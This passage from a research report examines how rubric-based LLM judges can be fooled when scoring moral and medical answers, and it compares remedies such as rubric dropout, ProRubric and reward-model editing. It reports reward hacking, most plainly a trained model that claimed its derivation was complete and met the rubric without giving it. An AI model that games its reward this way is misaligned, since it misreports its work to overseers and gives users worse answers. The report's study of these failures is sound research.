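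partial r = (0.4 − 0.7 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.05 / 0.618 ≈ 0.08.

The correlation between connectives and quality is 0.4, but length alone would produce a correlation of 0.35. Connectives account for 16 per cent of the variation in quality before controlling for length, and afterwards for less than 1 per cent of the variation that length does not explain.

These invented figures also show how fragile such a result is. If the first correlation were 0.45 instead of 0.4, the partial correlation would double to 0.16. With 500 answers, the margin of error is about 0.09, so a result of 0.08 wouldn't rule out zero. A researcher would need about 1,200 answers to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small.

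Controlling for length can also remove part of the real relationship between good reasoning and connectives. Including a second reason may make an answer longer and add another "because", so the added length is part of how good reasoning leads to more connectives. A partial correlation near zero means that connectives add little information about the reasoning once the answer's length is known, but the two could still be related.

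### Changing the markers or the reasons

An experiment can avoid this problem by editing the answers. A marker swap changes only the connectives, as in the counterfactual pairs used to test judge models. The reverse edit damages the reasons but keeps the connectives. For example, the sound answer to the nurse could become "The nurse should tell the doctor, because the patient is still at risk of bleeding and the doctor is already watching for it." The sentence is still as fluent, but its last clause removes the main reason for telling the doctor. If a scorer responds to the argument, its score should change a lot after this edit and hardly at all after a marker swap.

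Marker swaps are harder than they look. Removing "because" can change what a text claims, and removing "probably" always does. For example, "The nurse should not report her colleague because she is angry with him" can mean that anger is a bad reason for a report she may still have to make. "The nurse should not report her colleague. She is angry with him" means she should not report him at all. Even when removing "because" leaves the verdict unchanged, the second sentence may read as background instead of a reason.

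As a safeguard, people who don't know the purpose of the edit could write out the premises and conclusion of each version, and the experimenters could keep only the pairs for which they write the same argument. This would discard many pairs, and in most of the remaining ones the connective would be redundant. The experiment would then measure the effect of redundant connectives, which are the kind a model can add most easily. The graded arguments that experts wrote for *MoReBench* could be used for both kinds of edit.

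*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) damaged the content of medical answers in this way. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation, and a criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge gives it credit.

To see how common this was, they took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion. As a control, they had it delete only generic statements from the same answers. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

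| Judge | After deleting the required content | After deleting generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The control matters because judges change some decisions after any edit. Deleting the required content made GPT-4o-mini withdraw credit only about 11 percentage points more often than in the control, and GPT-5.4-mini 25 points more often. If GPT-5.5 left traces of the content behind, the judges were somewhat better than these figures suggest. The experiment didn't isolate connectives, but the same design would work for a moral rubric. A researcher could delete the comparison between the promise and the patient's life, keep "however" and "therefore", and count how often the judge still gives credit for weighing the two.

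### Measuring again after training

Both methods describe a scorer or a set of answers at one moment, but training on the score can change the answers. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated its measurements every 20 training steps. Each time, the judge that supplied the reward and a stronger judge from another company scored the same answers to questions that weren't in the training data.

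In medicine, both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. If one judge were always too generous by the same amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together. The difference could still come from a judge whose errors change as the answers change, so human ratings at a few of the checks would strengthen the evidence.

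For moral text, a researcher could save a model's answers at each training checkpoint and recalculate the correlation between the number of connectives and independent ratings of soundness. If training leaves every answer with a dozen connectives, the correlation will fall towards zero because the count no longer varies, and readers can't use the count to judge soundness. The researcher should track many markers, since penalizing one can lead the model to use another more.

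The checks should also start early. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its medical models, the score on doctors' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. Checks that started at step 240, when the decline began in Yang and colleagues' experiment, would have missed most of this change.

### Writing out the argument

Argument reconstruction removes an answer's original wording before anyone scores it. A person or model lists its premises, principle and conclusion separately. Here are the reconstructions of the sound and unsound answers about the nurse's promise.

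| | Sound answer | Unsound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | The patient may bleed, and nobody will watch for it unless the nurse speaks. | The colleague made a mistake. |
| Principle | A promise of silence gives way when keeping it endangers a patient's life. | A promise to someone who made a mistake isn't binding. |
| Conclusion | The promise doesn't bind the nurse here. | The promise doesn't bind the nurse. |

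With the connectives removed, the weak principle in the right-hand column is easy to see. Evaluators could then ask critical questions about each line. A model that does the reconstruction may fill in missing premises, so it should mark which lines come from the text and which it added.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested part of this skill in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A language model wrote out each argument as premises and a conclusion, and a human reviewer rejected about a third of the results. Twelve models then had to find either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. They didn't have to state the principle separately, though one of the premises often states it.

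A judge model compared the claims in each response with the reference argument. Recall is the share of reference claims that the model found, precision is the share of its own claims that matched, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The twelve models had average F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. These scores are low partly because models often listed three to six conclusions when the reference had one. A model that offers four possible conclusions, one of them right, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.4. Models also lost points for splitting a conclusion in two. For example, one reference conclusion was that deception and breaking promises are both wrong even when they cause no pain, and a model that stated this as two separate claims could score zero.

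Follow-up tests on five newer models confirmed that the format affected scores. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its F1 on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. When all five models received the same improved instructions, including an explanation of how they would be scored, their overall average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Kierans and colleagues conclude that format and framing caused a large part of the low scores. A method meant to assess moral arguments independently of their wording can therefore be sensitive to the wording of its own instructions.

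Another follow-up raises a more serious problem for scoring by reconstruction. When the researchers removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises, the models found the conclusion about as well as before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably better. The models evidently knew these famous arguments already. A model asked to reconstruct the unsound answer might likewise produce the standard case for reporting medical errors, regardless of the answer's content. This is simple to check with the four answers to the nurse. The reconstructions of the two sound answers should match each other, as should those of the two unsound answers, but the two pairs should differ.

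The evaluation is still a prototype. Its judge's ratings agreed only moderately with a human rater's (a kappa of 0.52), and there are no human scores for comparison. It also used well-formed arguments by philosophers, so it doesn't measure whether models can reconstruct bad arguments without repairing them, which scoring ordinary moral answers would require.

### Rewriting every answer in the same style

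A less drastic option is to have a model rewrite all the answers in one plain style before a judge compares them. This keeps the answers in prose and should remove most of the advantage of bullets, long words and stock phrases. It requires an extra model call for each answer, and the judge no longer scores the text the user will read, so clarity may need a separate score.

The larger risk is that the rewriting changes the argument. A rewriter might delete a hedge that correctly narrowed the verdict or add the missing mention of the patient to the unsound answer. Rewriting can also introduce systematic changes unrelated to the intended one. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, found it useful to model such changes separately when they used rewritten answers to study reward models. These changes do little harm to a comparison if they are the same in every answer, but they matter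 more if the rewriter alters some answers heavily and leaves others almost untouched, as it probably would when some were plain to begin with.

Garcia and colleagues rewrote moral arguments in simpler language to see how people would react to them, rather than to score the reasoning. Before relying on rewrites to score moral reasoning, a developer should check that the rewriter doesn't change whether an answer is sound.

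### Editing the reward model

Liu and colleagues left the answers alone and changed the reward model. Such a model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers. Its last layer, the reward head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. BiasReducer finds the direction in these numbers that goes with a feature such as confidence, and reduces the weights along that direction. If w is the list of weights and c the direction, then

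new w = w − λ × (w·c / c·c) × c,

where w·c multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and λ sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose there were only two numbers, the quality of the reasons, with a weight of 2, and confidence of tone, with a weight of 1. If the direction for confidence involved tone alone, c = (0, 1), a full edit (λ = 1) would change the weights from (2, 1) to (2, 0), removing only the weight on tone. But if confident answers in the data also tended to have better reasons, the direction might be c = (0.5, 1). The same edit would then give (1.2, −0.6), which reduces the weight on reasons and penalises confidence. Liu and colleagues limited such damage by rejecting edits that lowered accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than two percentage points.

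The table shows how often, on average, five reward models chose the better answer from pairs in which style could mislead them.

| Test | What makes the pairs difficult | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | The better answer has the plainer style | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | People preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one had at least as much formatting | 32.8% | 50.8% |
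| JudgeBiasBench | One answer has a superficial appeal, such as an assertive tone | 67.0% | 73.9% |

These are substantial gains, although 50.8 per cent is still no better than chance. Two small language models trained with one of the edited models gave answers that were 27 to 46 words shorter on average than when trained with the unedited one. A separate judge rated one model's answers slightly higher in quality and the other's about the same.

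The method needs access to the reward model's weights, so a developer who rents a judge model from another company can't use it. It covers seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and hedging, but not connectives, and its test categories didn't include moral arguments. Hedging would be the most delicate feature to edit in moral text, because the edit applies to every "probably", including those that match a verdict's confidence to the strength of its reasons.

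### Changing how rubric criteria count

Rubric dropout, the remedy Yang and colleagues proposed, makes it harder for a model to rely on any single criterion. At each training step, the program drops a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria and scores all answers to the same question on the rest. A model that opens every answer with a neat summary won't reliably earn points for good organisation, since that criterion is often missing.

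The largest model's score from the stronger judge, averaged over the last third of training, was 2.0 points higher in medicine and 7.0 higher in science with about half the criteria dropped than with the full rubric. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Nearly all settings were run only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

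Dropout adds no calls to the judge, but rubrics often contain the same requirement twice. If "explains its reasoning" and "is systematic" both reward a "therefore", dropping each with a probability of one half removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues got somewhat better results when they grouped similar criteria and dropped them together. But random dropping would also remove the criterion about the patient's danger from the nurse's rubric in about half the steps. Yang and colleagues suggest never dropping certain criteria, but they haven't tried this. Dropout also can't help much if the judge gives undeserved credit for connectives on every criterion, because the remaining criteria will have the same flaw. The experiments covered only medicine and science.

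*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a stricter remedy, ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the nurse's case, one group might require an answer to identify the risk of bleeding, acknowledge the promise and explain why one outweighs the other. An answer that only mentioned the promise in a bullet would then earn nothing for it. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points, such as treating the colleague's mistake as grounds for ignoring the promise.

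The table shows how a small model scored on the doctors' separate criteria after training with the different rewards.

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Points for each criterion, added up | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold jointly | 34.9 |
| ProRubric: rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 36.7 |
| No rubric training | 54.1 |

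The untrained model still gave the most appropriate advice. Strict all-or-nothing groups don't seem essential, since the judge in the fourth row, which read the whole list and gave one score, did equally well. None of the better rewards gives separate credit for each criterion.

Joint criteria can make the reward less informative. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers to the same question got identical rewards, and a model can't learn from answers that all score the same. Someone also has to decide which criteria belong together. In this study, a language model grouped them for medicine, science, dialogue and writing. In ethics the grouping would often be controversial, because act utilitarians could lose the whole group's points over one criterion biased against them, such as weighing the promise.

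### Refusing credit for empty claims

A developer can also tell the judge which tricks to ignore. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on science rubrics and found that it had learned to praise its own answers. When asked to derive a physics formula, the model wrote that the derivation was complete and that "the response meets the rubric criteria" without giving the derivation, and the judge awarded it full marks.

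The researchers searched for such phrases and found them in 75.2 per cent of the model's answers. The same judge then rescored those answers, with new instructions to give no credit for merely claiming to be correct and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average over all the answers dropped from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions and the judge's second reading, since a program that checked the quotations lowered the average only from 0.422 to 0.404.

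The score of a model trained by a different method fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because only 1.7 per cent of the model's answers contained the phrases and the researchers didn't rescore the rest. For their final results, they had another judge, GPT-4o-mini, score every answer.

The instructions for GPT-4o-mini address the problem with connectives most closely. They tell the judge to refuse credit when an answer repeats keywords "without the relationship, explanation, calculation, evidence, or conclusion the criterion requires". Under this rule, "I have weighed the promise against the patient's safety; therefore she should tell the doctor" would get no credit for weighing. Wang and colleagues don't report the separate effect of this clause. They also used the stricter grading only to measure models after training, so it isn't clear whether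 a model trained with it could learn to get around it.

Fan and Yoon built a similar check into training. For each criterion, their judge scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer with 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for content gets 0.1 on that criterion. Training without the evidence checks lowered the final score by 1.22 points on a test of medical conversations and by 2.59 points on questions about dental X-rays. These results come from one run for each setting.

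Stricter grading makes training more expensive, because the judge has to write more for every answer, and it may reject good answers that make a point indirectly. Both studies dealt with health or science, where a missing derivation or dosage is fairly easy to spot. An answer to a moral question can contain everything a criterion mentions and still be badly reasoned. If a criterion requires the answer to explain why the promise doesn't bind the nurse, a judge can quote the unsound answer word for word: "he made a mistake, and therefore a promise to him does not bind her". The quotation includes an explanation, but the judge still has to decide whether that explanation is good.
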